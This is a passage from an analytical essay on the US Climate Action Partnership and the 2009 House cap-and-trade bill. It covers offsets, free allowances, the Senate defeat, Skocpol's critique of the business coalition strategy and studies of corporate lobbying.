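| Cap in 2030 | 58% | Roughly 56–67% (estimated from CBO figures) |
| Cap in 2050 | 20% | 17% |
| Offsets allowed each year | 2 billion tons at first, and 3 billion at most | 2 billion tons at most |
| Domestic offsets | Up to 1.5 billion tons | Up to 1 billion tons |
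| International offsets | Up to 1.5 billion tons | 1 billion tons, or up to 1.5 billion if firms used few domestic ones |
| Allowances given away free | A "significant portion", with no total | 70.4% in 2012, 82.5% in 2016, about 30% from 2031 |
| Main free recipients | Local electricity and gas utilities (about 40%), exposed manufacturers, power generators | Local utilities, exposed manufacturers, coal-fired generators, refiners, states and others |

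The bill's 2020 target was the midpoint of USCAP's range, and its 2050 target was slightly stricter than USCAP's. The bill's 2030 figure is an estimate. The bill allowed 1,035 million tons in 2050, which was 17% of what the covered companies emitted in 2005, so their 2005 emissions were about 6.1 billion tons. The CBO expected the cap to peak at about 5.5 billion tons in 2016 and then fall by 100 to 150 million tons a year. At that rate, the cap would be between 3.4 and 4.1 billion tons in 2030. USCAP's 2030 target of 58% of 2005 emissions, or about 3.5 billion tons, is within that range.

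(The cap rose until 2016 because the bill phased in different industries. Power plants and fuel suppliers came under it in 2012, other large industrial sites in 2014 and gas distributors in 2016.)

Offsets could have made these targets much less demanding. The cap in 2020 would have been about 5.1 billion tons. If companies had also used all 2 billion tons of offsets, they could have emitted about 7.1 billion tons, a billion more than in 2005. If many of the offsets were bogus, the country could have reported meeting its target while its emissions rose. This danger was central to the liberal website ThinkProgress's attack on the Blueprint, headlined *NRDC and EDF endorse the weak, coal-friendly, rip-offset-heavy USCAP climate plan*.

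The Congressional Budget Office forecast that companies would use about 640 million tons of offsets in 2020, less than a third of the limit, partly because the United States would need time to negotiate agreements with the countries that would supply them. Even so, it found that offsets would lower the price of an allowance in 2012 by $35, to about $16. The companies and anyone worried about energy bills therefore had good reason to care about offsets.

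The House committee's bill was stricter than the Blueprint in protecting companies from price spikes. USCAP wanted a very large reserve of extra offsets and borrowed allowances, which the government could sell when prices rose too far. Companies could have used these offsets on top of the ordinary limit on offsets. The bill also had a reserve, but the EPA would have filled it with about 2.7 billion of the allowances already authorised.

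### Who got the free allowances

USCAP's members agreed on principles for sharing out the allowances but left most of the percentages to Congress. They recommended that about 40% of the value go to local distribution companies, the regulated utilities that deliver electricity and gas to homes and businesses. They also wanted direct rebates for low-income households and help for manufacturers that used a lot of energy and competed with firms in countries without carbon limits. They proposed phasing out free allowances for businesses as cleaner technology became available.

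The House bill followed this general pattern. Holt and Whitney list energy-intensive manufacturers, coal-fired generators that sell into competitive markets, and petroleum refiners among the recipients of free allowances. Car makers would benefit from 3% of the allowances through grants to build plug-in and other advanced vehicles. The bill also included an energy rebate for low-income families.

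Polluters would have kept only part of the value of the 82.5% of allowances given away free. The government would have given some to states and other bodies that had no emissions to cover, and they could have sold these to pay for public programmes. Utilities would have received many of the rest on behalf of their customers. In 2016 the free allowances would have been worth about $94 billion at the CBO's estimated price of $21 each.

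The Congressional Budget Office treated free allowances as government spending. It reasoned that giving someone $100 worth of allowances to sell has the same result as selling the allowances and giving that person the cash. On this accounting, the final House bill would have raised $873 billion over ten years and spent $864 billion of it, leaving only about $9 billion to reduce the deficit.

### A hypothetical coal-heavy utility

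Suppose a regulated utility emits 20 million tons of carbon dioxide in 2012, mostly by burning coal. It sells 20 million megawatt-hours of electricity to 2 million households, or 10 megawatt-hours each. The government gives it 15 million free allowances. These quantities are hypothetical, but the price of $16 an allowance is the CBO's estimate for that year.

If the utility had to buy all of its allowances, it would pay $320 million. State regulators normally let utilities recover such costs from customers, so each household's bill would rise by $160 a year. With free allowances worth $240 million, the utility has to buy only another 5 million, for $80 million. If it passes the full $240 million in savings on to its customers, each household saves $120 and pays $40 extra.

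The utility's owners receive none of this money directly, but they benefit from having fewer angry customers and from avoiding the lost sales that a large price rise could cause. If regulators instead let the utility charge households the full $160 each while keeping the free allowances, the owners would collect an unearned $240 million a year. The rule about who receives the value therefore matters as much as the number of allowances, which is why USCAP's members preferred regulated utilities as recipients. The Blueprint states that these utilities would have to pass on the entire value and calls for oversight to ensure that they do.

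Depending on how a utility passes on the value, it can still weaken the incentive to save electricity. If the utility uses the $240 million to hold down its rates, they rise by only $4 per megawatt-hour. If it charges customers the full $16 and sends every household a fixed credit of $120, the average bill is the same as with the lower rates, but a family that uses one megawatt-hour less saves $16 in carbon costs instead of $4. The Blueprint allowed both lower rates and programmes to reduce demand.

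The utility has a reason to cut its own emissions under either arrangement. Each ton it cuts means one less allowance to buy or one more to sell, as long as its free allocation does not shrink when its emissions do. Regulators could weaken this incentive by requiring the utility to pass all of those gains on to customers too.

No regulator sets prices for a generator that sells power on the open market. Suppose it also emits 20 million tons and so needs allowances worth $320 million. The carbon price raises electricity prices, and the company earns back $192 million from the increase. Its remaining loss is $128 million, which 8 million free allowances would cover. If the government gave it 15 million, its owners would come out $112 million ahead. USCAP tried to prevent such windfalls by recommending that these generators receive only enough free allowances to cover costs they could not readily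 pass on. Officials would then have to estimate those costs, and each company would benefit from a high estimate.

At $16 an allowance, USCAP's annual dues would buy 6,250 allowances, which would cover less than three hours of the hypothetical utility's emissions. The dues could hardly have discouraged a company that thought membership would affect the formula. At the CBO's estimated 2019 price of $26, the same 15 million free allowances would rise in value to $390 million.

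### What the bill took away

The House bill would also have limited powers that governments already had. Skocpol reports that courts had confirmed that the EPA could regulate greenhouse gases under existing law, and that President Obama's first budget requested 38% more funding for the agency to support new efforts to do so. The Congressional Research Service's *Climate Change* (2009), which compares the House and Senate bills, reports that both would have restricted the EPA's authority over these gases under the Clean Air Act, though in different ways.

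Companies had reason to want this limit on the EPA's authority because, without it, a power plant could buy all the allowances it needed and then face a separate EPA order to cut its emissions. For environmental groups, that authority was insurance. Without the limit, the EPA could have acted without a new law if the cap turned out to be too loose or offsets undermined it.

The bill kept the EPA in climate policy and gave it new work in some areas. The EPA would have run the cap-and-trade system and set greenhouse gas standards for various kinds of transport, and the bill included performance standards for coal plants. It would have replaced some of the agency's broad authority with specific duties, which would have been easier for Congress to predict and for companies to plan for.

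The draft law would have required states to suspend their own greenhouse gas trading programmes for some years. USCAP's members had asked for a single national market with a single carbon price. They acknowledged states' important role, but wanted to avoid conflicts between state and federal programmes that would raise costs.

A respectable economic argument supports the suspension. Suppose the two invented firms from earlier, A and B, are under a national limit of 160 tons. If A's state forces it to cut another 10 tons, A can sell 10 spare allowances to B, which can then emit 10 tons more. Total emissions remain 160 tons, and the state has spent its residents' money to make B's allowances cheaper. The Blueprint makes a similar point about rules that apply to only some industries under a cap.

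But the argument holds only while the federal cap is what limits emissions. If offsets were cheap and unreliable, or a later Congress loosened the cap, a state with its own programme could still reduce total emissions. A state can also prevent its extra cuts from allowing more emissions elsewhere by cancelling the allowances they free up. Suspending the state programmes would therefore have reduced duplication but made climate policy depend more heavily on one federal law. Because the bill never became law, neither the EPA nor the states had to give up these powers.

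### The House vote

The House passed the bill on 26 June 2009, by 219 votes to 212. Skocpol gives the date as 29 June, which appears to be a mistake. Holt and Whitney date the recorded vote to 26 June, as does the announcement Speaker Pelosi's office published that day, *American Clean Energy and Security Act Passes House* (2009).

The National Wildlife Federation had left USCAP months before the vote, but it supported the bill, which resembled the coalition's plan. That evening, its *Historic Vote for Energy Independence and Wildlife* (2009) called the vote "the most important conservation vote in a generation". According to the League of Conservation Voters' *Climate Change and Clean Energy*, this was the first time either chamber of Congress had passed an economy-wide cap on greenhouse gases.

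The bill passed the House narrowly. ProPublica's *House Vote 477* lists 211 Democrats and eight Republicans in favor, and 44 Democrats and 168 Republicans against. If four of those eight Republicans had voted no, the bill would have failed by one vote.

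## Did corporate backing win votes, and why was there no law?

In June 2009 eight House Republicans voted for the climate bill. A year later no Republican senator would support any version of it, and in July 2010 the Senate's Democratic leader, Harry Reid, gave up without holding a vote. USCAP had counted on its companies to win some Republican votes. People who fought for the bill or studied it afterwards still disagree about whether this was a bad plan or a reasonable one that had bad luck.

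### From the House vote to July 2010

During the August 2009 recess, demonstrators from the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement that had started that February, attacked the climate bill and President Obama's health reform at House Democrats' public meetings. Opponents also ran advertisements that called the bill "cap and tax" and claimed it would cost each family up to $3,100 a year in higher energy bills. Supporters had little ready in reply. David Roberts, who covered the fight for Grist, wrote that environmentalists "cracked a beer and put their feet up" after the House vote. Clean Energy Works, their main campaign aimed at the Senate, was only just starting.

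Several attempts at a Senate compromise then failed. In January 2010 Scott Brown, a Republican, won the Massachusetts seat that Ted Kennedy had held, and the Democrats lost their sixtieth vote. On 20 April the Deepwater Horizon oil rig, drilling for BP, exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, making it much harder to offer oil-state senators anything in return for their support. Lindsey Graham, a Republican who had been working on a bill with John Kerry, withdrew, saying the Democrats' stand on immigration had offended him. Other senators proposed a cap on electric utilities alone, or a carbon tax with the revenue returned to citizens, but no organised coalition supported either idea.

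Accounts differ on how close the bill came to passing. The economist Meng, in *Political lobbying and climate policy*, describes the Democrats as a handful of votes short. Skocpol writes that no version had any prospect of getting close to 60 votes. The Senate never voted on the bill, so there is no count to settle the question.

### Three companies leave USCAP

ConocoPhillips, BP America and Caterpillar announced on 16 February 2010 that they would not renew their memberships. ConocoPhillips (2010) said it still supported mandatory federal limits on emissions. Its chief executive, Jim Mulva, complained that the House bill and the Senate proposals put American refineries at a disadvantage against foreign ones and ignored how natural gas could cut emissions. A BP spokesman quoted in AFP's *Companies leave US climate coalition* (2010) blamed Congress's concessions to coal and expected them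 to keep demand for gas flat or falling for 10 to 15 years.

The two oil companies also argued that the bills had moved away from USCAP's Blueprint on transport fuels. They had tried to change this from inside the coalition. *Oil Giants BP, ConocoPhillips Drop Out of US Climate Action Partnership* (Inside Climate News, 2010) describes a proposal that oil companies circulated there in late 2009 to shift costs from refiners to drivers through a fee on fuel. The other members apparently never accepted it.

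The bill's sponsors needed coal-state votes and won some of them by giving coal-burning utilities a bigger share of the allowances. That left less for refiners, including companies that had already joined the coalition. This limits how far a coalition can grow by handing out allowances.

It's less clear that the departures hurt the bill, since the companies may have left because it was already failing. The Democrats had lost their sixtieth vote the month before, and the Copenhagen climate conference in December had ended without a binding treaty. A company that expected the bill to fail had little reason to keep making concessions for it. Myron Ebell, who campaigned against the bill, welcomed the resignations as a sign that big companies recognised that cap and trade was dead in Congress. Shell stayed in the coalition (Petroleum News, *BP, Conoco drop out of USCAP; Shell stays*, 2010), and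 USCAP said three other companies had joined over the past year.

Their earlier support may not have helped the bill much anyway. BP, ConocoPhillips and Shell all belonged to the American Petroleum Institute while they were in USCAP. The institute fought cap and trade and organised "Energy Citizens" rallies against the bill in the summer of 2009. Inside Climate News reports that Greenpeace urged BP and Shell to leave the institute. A senator could point to Shell's support for a carbon cap or to its trade association's opposition, whichever suited him.

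### A party that no longer followed business

Skocpol attributes the defeat to a mistaken assumption by USCAP's organisers that Republican legislators would listen to large companies. By 2009, she argues, those legislators had more to fear from conservative activists and donors, who could end their careers in a primary election.

Part of Skocpol's evidence comes from the League of Conservation Voters, which scores members of Congress from 0 to 100 on how often they vote for environmental measures. The gap between the average Democrat and the average Republican grew from 29 points in 1990 to 63.5 in 2000 and 73.5 in 2010. Republican voters moved away from environmental protection much less than Republican politicians did, so she attributes most of the change to the party's donors, think tanks and, later, media.

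The share of Americans who told Gallup they worried a great deal about global warming rose from 26% in 2004 to 41% in March 2007, as Al Gore's film reached a wide audience and a United Nations panel published an alarming report. Concern then fell. The political scientist Frederick Mayer found in television transcripts from February 2007 that Fox News switched that month from plain reporting on the panel to stories about a climate hoax. Republican scepticism rose sharply at around the same time. This does not prove that Fox caused the change, but conservative voters had clearly started to become more sceptical before Obama took office.

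Environmental leaders had hoped that Senator John McCain, who co-sponsored cap-and-trade bills in 2003 and 2005, would bring other Republicans to a deal. "We invested a lot in John McCain," one of them told Skocpol. But his environmental scores from 2007 to 2009 were lower than those of his party's leaders in Congress. The scores may partly reflect absences, since he spent much of that time running for president and missed the 2008 climate vote. In 2010 he faced a primary challenge from J.D. Hayworth, a conservative radio host. That year Tea Party voters and donors defeated Mike Castle of Delaware, who had supported cap and trade, and Senator Bob Bennett of Utah. Support from the head of Duke Energy would not have protected McCain from those voters and donors.

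This is a persuasive account of why Republican senators deserted the bill, but it leaves some doubt about when the plan became hopeless. USCAP needed only a few unusual Republicans, and six Republican senators had voted for McCain's bill in 2003, when the gap between the parties was already huge. The threat of primary challenges in 2009 and 2010 therefore probably explains more of the final collapse than the long drift before it, and the Tea Party appeared a month after USCAP published its Blueprint. Skocpol thinks the environmentalists had ample warning from the scorecards. Roberts accepts her main point but says she exaggerates how clueless they were, because in 2006 and 2007 many people on the centre-left thought the era of hard-right politics was ending.

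### Did the companies move any votes?

Senate votes offer a crude comparison of support before and after USCAP launched in 2007. Cap-and-trade bills got 43 votes in 2003 and 38 in 2005. The Lieberman-Warner bill got 48 in 2008, and its supporters claimed that at least six absent senators would have backed it if it had come close to 60. But the Democrats' large gains in Congress in 2006 could explain the increase on their own.

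In *Carbon Geography*, Cragg, Zhou and colleagues modelled how 427 representatives voted on the bill in the House, using each district's household income and carbon emissions per head, and each representative's ideology, measured from all their recorded votes. Ideology mattered most. Representatives who were one standard deviation more conservative were 60 percentage points less likely to vote yes. Doubling a district's emissions per head went with a 15-point drop in the probability of a yes vote, and doubling its household income went with a 25-point rise.

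The link between a district's emissions and the climate vote probably reflected something specific to climate policy, rather than districts' opposition to everything Obama proposed. When Cragg and colleagues applied the same kind of model to the March 2010 vote on health care, they found no statistically significant link between a district's emissions and that vote.

One result fits the idea that deals with companies helped win votes. Representatives were less likely to vote yes if industry produced a large share of their district's emissions, but a large share from power plants made no statistically significant difference. Cragg and colleagues suggest that power companies may not have fought the bill hard because they could pass its costs on to customers. The free allowances for utilities could also have softened their opposition. But the model has no variable for USCAP members' plants or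 employees, so it cannot show that the coalition changed anyone's vote.

If the deals did win votes, those votes probably came from Democrats. The House Energy and Commerce Committee was an unpromising place to write a climate bill because its members represented high-carbon districts, as Cragg and Kahn (2009) found. It approved the bill after Democrats from such districts bargained hard over the terms. The House needed only a simple majority, so winning over coal-state Democrats could decide the result there, but the Senate needed Republican votes as well.

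Two analyses linked campaign donations to representatives' positions on the bill, but neither can show whether the money changed votes, because companies often give to politicians who already agree with them. An informal statistical analysis in Grist's *The epic battle for the Senate part 1* found that representatives who took money from the coal industry's political action committees were less likely to support the bill, while those who took money from nuclear and alternative energy companies were more likely to. MAPLight's *How Money Watered Down the Climate Bill* (2009) found that House members tended to favour changes that would benefit their donors.

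In the most ambitious study, *The social cost of lobbying over climate policy* (2019), Meng and Rode first had to work out which companies stood to gain or lose from the bill. They used a prediction market, in which people bet on whether the United States would adopt the law, because they did not want to rely on the companies' own statements. The price of a bet tracked the bill's perceived chances from day to day, and they measured how each company's share price moved as those chances changed. If a company's shares fell by 0.1% whenever the bill's chances rose by two percentage points, going from no chance to certainty would cost the company 5% of its value.

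They matched these estimates to federal lobbying records. According to Meng, companies spent more than $700 million lobbying on the bill, about 14% of all lobbying expenditure in 2009 and 2010. DeSmog's *Lobbying Against Key US Climate Regulation 'Cost Society $60 Billion,' Study Finds* (2019) reports that a company's spending was significantly related to the bill's expected effect on its share price. Companies that expected to lose from the bill lobbied more effectively than those that expected to gain.

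Meng and Rode put this result into a game-theoretic model of a lobbying contest and calculated that lobbying as a whole cut the bill's chances of passing by 13 percentage points. Big Think's *Study quantifies the effects of political lobbying on climate policy* gives the drop as 55% to 42%. Meng and Rode valued the loss at $60 billion in expected climate damage, which implies that the law would have prevented about $460 billion of damage.

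The 13-point estimate depends on the study's model, because nobody can observe the bill's chances without lobbying. It also covers all corporate lobbying, so it does not isolate USCAP's effect. The coalition's companies may well have helped the bill while opponents hurt it more. Still, the study gives reason to doubt that a coalition can cancel out corporate opposition by recruiting friendly companies of a similar size.

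According to a summary of the study by emLab, Meng's research group, lobbying has diminishing returns, and Congress could improve a future bill's odds by choosing more carefully which firms get free permits. Skocpol's argument would cast doubt on this remedy, which amounts to better bargaining with companies. If Republican senators were answering to primary voters, as she believes, better-targeted permits might have quietened a few more companies without winning any Republican votes.

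### The comparison with health reform

Obama's health reform went through the same Congress and became law in March 2010. It faced the same Tea Party protests, and Brown's victory endangered it too. Skocpol thinks it survived partly because an outside campaign, run independently of the negotiators, organised constituents and membership groups to put pressure on legislators.

She has in mind Health Care for America Now (HCAN), a coalition of unions, consumer organisations and community groups that raised $47 million over two years. About $27 million came from Atlantic Philanthropies, a foundation with no established history in health policy, and the rest from other foundations, individual donors and members' dues. Atlantic had also considered a plan from the consumer group FamiliesUSA to work in fifteen battleground states. HCAN proposed to organise in all fifty and contract a lead organisation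 in each to run events and lobby. It planned to pressure nearly every Democrat in Congress, including those who already said they supported reform.

HCAN required organisations on its steering committee to assign two staff members to the campaign and contribute at least $500,000 in resources, normally including $100,000 in cash, as much as a year's dues at USCAP. They also agreed on specific goals, including the "public option", a government insurance plan that would compete with private insurers. When that proved impossible to pass, HCAN dropped it and kept pressing Democrats to enact the rest of the bill.

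Climate campaigners had far more money for reaching the public than HCAN did. Al Gore's Alliance for Climate Protection had a budget of about $80 million to $100 million a year, and Clean Energy Works reportedly spent about $50 million on advertising during the Senate debate. Two years of the Alliance's budget plus that advertising would come to $210 million to $250 million, four to five times what HCAN raised. Clean Energy Works also reportedly had about 200 organisers in 28 states, but most of the climate campaigners' money went on advertisements, which promised jobs and energy security in general terms and hardly explained what the bill would do for an ordinary family. In a May 2009 Rasmussen poll, only 24% of respondents said they understood what "cap and trade" meant.

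Foundations that followed *Design to Win* gave heavily to expert work and negotiation, but nobody built a national network that could keep pushing when the negotiations stalled. Greenpeace, Friends of the Earth and 350.org had always thought USCAP was too friendly to business. In spring 2010, they and the Sierra Club were angry that Senate negotiators were willing to give up the EPA's existing authority over greenhouse gases. HCAN's members had kept supporting the health bill despite their disappointment over the public option, but these groups moved further away from the climate bill. Skocpol faults them for never asking whether they should have helped pass a weak law and strengthened it later.

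HCAN's effect on the vote is hard to establish. Skocpol and a colleague interviewed Washington insiders who had worked on the health bill, especially in the Senate, and they all dismissed HCAN's contribution. Skocpol believes they overlooked HCAN's pressure on House Democrats in their districts. That is plausible, since legislators seldom like to admit they acted under pressure, but it rests on her judgement rather than on a count of votes HCAN changed.

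The two bills also needed different votes. Health reform had been a Democratic goal for decades, and it passed the Senate on Christmas Eve 2009 with the votes of all 58 Democrats and the two independents who caucused with them. After Brown's victory, Democrats could complete it through reconciliation, a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority. The climate bill had never passed the Senate, and many Democrats from coal and oil states opposed it. An outside campaign like HCAN's might have won over some of them, but it would have had much less influence on Republican senators who feared their own primary voters.

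*Climate Shift*, a 2011 report led by Matthew Nisbet of American University, argued that environmental groups had enough money to compete with their opponents on equal terms. Critics partly debunked this claim. Skocpol thinks Nisbet considerably overstated the reformers' resources, but she accepts that the USCAP effort was probably better funded than any earlier environmental campaign for a law. She objects that he says too little about how the reformers spent the money. Nisbet wanted funders to give more to research and clean technology, which may be sensible but does not explain how the money already spent could have produced a law.

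### The recession, the president and the filibuster

Judith Layzer, a political scientist at MIT, titled her study of the episode "Cold Front: How the Recession Stalled Obama's Clean Energy Agenda". A slump would understandably hurt a bill that raises energy prices. Cragg and colleagues cite Gallup polls and research on Google searches as signs that the recession reduced people's desire to deal with climate change.

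Skocpol replies that the House passed the climate bill during the slump, and that health reform passed both chambers in the same conditions. Public concern about the climate had also begun to fall in 2007, before the recession. The sociologist Robert Brulle and two colleagues compared quarterly changes in concern with several possible causes, and found that partisan debate had the largest effect and the economy a modest one.

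These are good reasons to reject the recession as a complete explanation, but they don't show that it was unimportant. A family that had lost its job-based insurance could see what health reform might do for it, whereas the climate bill would have meant higher energy prices in return for distant, widely shared benefits. The recession could easily have hurt the climate bill more than health reform, and the claim about $3,100 a year would have particularly alarmed people worried about losing their jobs.

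Many environmental leaders preferred to blame Obama. In a post-mortem published days after Reid gave up, Dan Lashof of the Natural Resources Defense Council blamed Republican obstruction, but he also criticised Obama for putting health reform first and environmentalists for being too patient with the White House. He thought USCAP should have brought more business interests into the bargaining.

More effort from Obama probably would not have changed the result. The White House had helped to round up the final votes in the House, and an aide to Markey said the bill would not have passed there otherwise. The administration preferred to commit the president only when a majority was nearly in place. When advocates asked for more help in the Senate, Obama's chief of staff, Rahm Emanuel, told them to "get me some Republicans". Fred Krupp of EDF had long worked with Republicans, and Skocpol finds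 it implausible that Obama could have persuaded those whom Krupp could not. She also heard supporters of health reform complain that Obama was too passive, and their bill passed.

The filibuster is harder to dismiss as an explanation. After Brown's victory, the Democrats and their allies had 59 seats. In 2003, ten Democrats had voted against the McCain-Lieberman bill. If ten had done so again in 2010, the remaining 49 would have needed 11 Republicans to reach 60, nearly twice as many as had supported such a bill in McCain's best year. If a simple majority had been enough, they would have needed two. Regional interests also matter. Cragg and colleagues found that senators from high-carbon states were less likely to support the 2008 bill, even after accounting for ideology.

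The climate blogger Joe Romm insisted that 51 senators supported a bill in 2010 and that Obama could have pushed it through by reconciliation. Replying in Grist, Skocpol called this a fantasy. An insider had told her that in April 2009 more than two dozen Democrats voted with Republicans to rule out reconciliation for climate legislation. She argued that many Midwestern Democrats did not want a rule that would force them to take the blame for passing or killing a bill. The 60-vote threshold was partly their own choice, and changing it would have required pressure on them in their home states.

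### A bad plan or bad luck?

Roberts warned against treating the bill's defeat as inevitable. He argued that it would have passed with small changes, such as no filibuster or a recession at another time, and that everyone would then be praising USCAP's strategy. He still considered the radicalisation of the Republican Party the main cause of the defeat. He added that Skocpol was as vulnerable as anyone to finding the lesson she expected.

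If Meng and Rode's 42% figure reflects bettors' views at the time, those bettors did not think the bill was hopeless. They may have misread the Republican Party as badly as USCAP did. But the figure is a useful check on hindsight, which makes the signs of failure look more obvious than they were. Skocpol herself says that nothing about the plan looked irrational when Obama took office.

Eric Pooley, a vice president of EDF, suggested that a loss sometimes reflects poor execution rather than a bad game plan. Skocpol objected in Grist that this explanation would encourage environmental groups to repeat the same approach with minor changes. Her worry is reasonable, since by 2012 Krupp was calling for another bipartisan deal. But how people would use Pooley's explanation has no bearing on whether it is true.

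The defeat of one bill can't settle the matter, because the possible causes all operated at once. Republicans were radicalising, the economy was weak, the Senate required 60 votes and several Democrats represented coal states. Removing any one of these might have saved the bill or made no difference. The defeat also doesn't show that corporate support was useless, since the deals with utilities may have been essential to the bill's narrow House majority. Nobody ran the alternative campaign that Skocpol recommends. If someone had organised all fifty states behind a carbon cap in 2008, it might have passed, or coal-state senators might still have voted against it.

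## What did the companies gain, and did the environmental groups give too much?

USCAP's companies received no free allowances because the climate bill died in the Senate. But they got a draft law that was much more favorable to them than a plain cap with auctioned allowances, and five environmental groups had endorsed it. Skocpol thinks the groups were always likely to give up more than the companies, because the groups had fewer ways to protect themselves.

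### The argument from unequal positions

Skocpol calls the bargain inside USCAP "inherently asymmetrical". Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A company could help to write the most favourable draft available and also belong to a business association that lobbied against it.
2. An environmental group had no equivalent. If it signed the deal and then campaigned for a tougher one, the deal would fall apart.
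3. The environmental groups wanted a law more than the companies did.
4. A negotiator who has fewer options and needs the deal more will give more, and will do so repeatedly.
5. So the environmental groups would keep conceding.

She believes this happened, and writes that the groups that stayed in USCAP "steadily gave ground" on free allowances and offsets through 2009 and 2010.

Part of the problem, in her view, was personal. Fred Krupp of EDF had built his career on the idea that deals with business could save the environment, so he could hardly let this one collapse. Foundation money may have added to the pressure, since a group that takes a large grant to negotiate has little to show for it if it walks out. (This is a guess about incentives, and Skocpol doesn't make it herself.)

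How much each side gives depends heavily on what it would get if the talks failed. Suppose a climate deal is worth 100 points, and a company and an environmental group each get what they could have had without a deal, then split the rest evenly. If the company would get 40 points without a deal and the group would get nothing, they split the other 60, and the company ends up with 70 points and the group with 30. But suppose the EPA will regulate if Congress doesn't. Without a deal, the company would then get only 10 points and the group would get 20. They split the remaining 70, so the group ends up with 55 points and the company with 45.

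The threat of EPA regulation was real in early 2009, so the companies also had something to lose if negotiations failed. Skocpol gives this too little weight. Her argument is stronger for 2010, when a company could reasonably hope that the bill would fail and that a more conservative Congress would also restrain the EPA.

### Members on both sides

BP, ConocoPhillips and Shell fit this argument. They were members of USCAP while the American Petroleum Institute, to which all three also belonged, organised rallies against the House bill.

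Some of the utilities, by contrast, broke with their trade associations in 2009. Duke Energy, whose chief executive Jim Rogers was prominent in USCAP, left the National Association of Manufacturers that year. In September it also left the American Coalition for Clean Coal Electricity, complaining that influential members would not support climate legislation in 2009 or 2010. Later that month, USCAP members PG&E, PNM Resources and Exelon announced that they would leave the US Chamber of Commerce over its stance on climate. Apple, which was not in USCAP, left the Chamber in October. Nike gave up its seat on the board but remained a member.

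These departures show that a company could find it too embarrassing to support both sides. But the utilities left about three months after the House vote, so they had belonged to both camps while USCAP's plan was doing best. No oil company in USCAP left the Petroleum Institute over the bill.

Clean power explains some of this pattern. Exelon ran the country's largest fleet of nuclear plants, and PG&E burned very little coal, so a carbon price would have hurt many of their rivals more. But Duke and PNM burned a lot of coal and left their associations anyway.

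Belonging to a hostile association is also weaker evidence of hedging than it looks, because trade associations also deal with taxes, labour law and safety standards, and a company may stay for those reasons after losing the internal argument about carbon. To show that Shell, for example, wanted the institute to fight the bill, we would need to know what Shell's representatives said in the institute's meetings. The effect on a senator may have been much the same either way, since the institute spent its members' dues on opposing the bill whatever each member privately thought.

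Joining USCAP also exposed companies to political attack. Robert Murray, who ran the coal company Murray Energy, called its members "un-American" for allying with "enemies of coal". A utility that bought coal from companies like his, or a manufacturer that sold them machinery, had some reason not to support climate policy publicly unless it meant it.

### Did the groups keep conceding?

The evidence that the environmental groups made repeated concessions is mixed. They did rather well on targets, since the House bill set a slightly stricter goal for 2050 and a lower ceiling on offsets than the Blueprint did.

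They did worse on free allowances. Skocpol notes that Obama's first budget had treated cap and trade as a major source of federal revenue for the next decade. The House bill would have left almost none of that revenue for reducing the deficit.

It isn't clear that the structure of USCAP caused this. Democrats from coal districts could block the bill in committee, and they would have demanded concessions for their votes even if USCAP had never existed. The sponsors made those concessions partly at the expense of oil refiners, including USCAP members BP and ConocoPhillips. If companies had simply been stronger than environmental groups inside the coalition, those two should have done better.

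A direct test would compare successive drafts from the private talks and record who changed position on each point. Skocpol does not do this, and leaves the details of the negotiations to Eric Pooley's book *The Climate War*. She explains well why the environmental groups were vulnerable, but her evidence of how much they lost as a result is much weaker.

The National Wildlife Federation's exit from USCAP in early 2009 also complicates her claim that environmental groups could not push for more without wrecking the deal. The coalition continued without the federation, which still campaigned for the House bill. EDF or NRDC probably could not have done the same, because they had been in the talks from early on and their departure would have left the companies with little environmental cover.

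Groups outside USCAP were free to demand a tougher law. Greenpeace and Friends of the Earth did, but they disliked the coalition's bill too much to help improve and pass it. Skocpol thinks health reformers had an advantage because Health Care for America Now argued for a more ambitious bill without abandoning the one on offer. With an ally like that, Krupp could have told the companies that he needed better terms to keep the left's support.

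### Why a company might back a rule that costs it money

*Oppose, Support, or Hedge?* (Meckling 2015) explains a firm's strategy by whether a policy would leave it better or worse off and how much pressure for regulation it perceives. A firm that expects to lose will oppose the policy when pressure is low and hedge when it thinks regulation is coming anyway. A firm that expects to gain will support the policy when pressure is high, but may not take part when pressure is low.

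In this scheme, hedging includes paying both sides, but also accepting a tolerable rule to avoid a worse one, which a company can do sincerely.

The scheme fits USCAP's history fairly well. Nearly all of the large companies in the survey Pew published in 2006 expected federal limits soon, and many of them had joined USCAP within a year. ConocoPhillips, BP, Caterpillar, Xerox and the insurance broker Marsh left in February 2010, when the bill was in trouble. But a scheme with four categories can fit most behaviour after the fact. The evidence for it would be stronger if someone had used it in 2007 to predict correctly which members would leave first.

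Grumbach (2015), in *Polluting industries as climate protagonists*, questions whether firms prefer market-based regulation to the status quo, an assumption behind much of the enthusiasm for business allies. He argues that scholars of management and regulation have taken this for granted. It is a much stronger claim than that firms prefer market-based regulation to other regulation. Suppose a utility would pay nothing under current law, $50 million a year under cap and trade and $80 million under EPA orders. If it expects the EPA to act, it will campaign for cap and trade. Once it sees a chance of escaping both, it will lose interest, even though its preferences haven't changed. A press release praising cap and trade therefore doesn't show whether the company would still support it without the EPA threat.

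Some firms, though, can prefer regulation to none. Kennard's *The Enemy of My Enemy* (2020) uses a mathematical model to show how a firm can profit from a rule that raises its own costs, provided it raises a rival's costs much more. In the model, two firms sell the same product. One has newer equipment or cleaner electricity, so regulation adds less to the cost of each unit it makes. The dirtier firm cuts its output, the price rises, and the cleaner firm sells more at a better margin. These gains outweigh the cleaner firm's extra cost only if that cost is less than half its rival's.

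Suppose two competing firms each sell 4 million units at a profit of $4 per unit, for a total of $16 million each. A new rule adds 50 cents to the cleaner firm's cost per unit and $2 to the dirtier firm's. In Kennard's model, the dirtier firm's sales fall to about 2.8 million units and its profit to $8 million. The cleaner firm's sales rise to about 4.3 million units and its profit to $18.8 million, so it has a reason to lobby for the rule.

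If the government then limits the dirtier firm's cost increase to 75 cents a unit, the cleaner firm's profit falls to $15.3 million. This is less than it made with no rule, so it now has a reason to oppose the rule. Kennard proves that reducing the dirtier firm's costs can, for this reason, lead to less regulation overall. She concludes that free permits and other subsidies can affect which companies support a climate law.

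A coalition that wins over high-emitting companies with financial help may therefore lose the low-emitting ones. BP complained in 2010 that Congress's concessions to coal would hold back demand for gas, which is consistent with this. But the result depends on the form of the help. A free allocation that grows with a firm's output makes each extra unit cheaper to produce. A fixed gift of allowances makes the firm richer, but for every ton it emits, the firm still has to use up an allowance it could have sold, so it has no reason to charge less.

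### Evidence from the House bill

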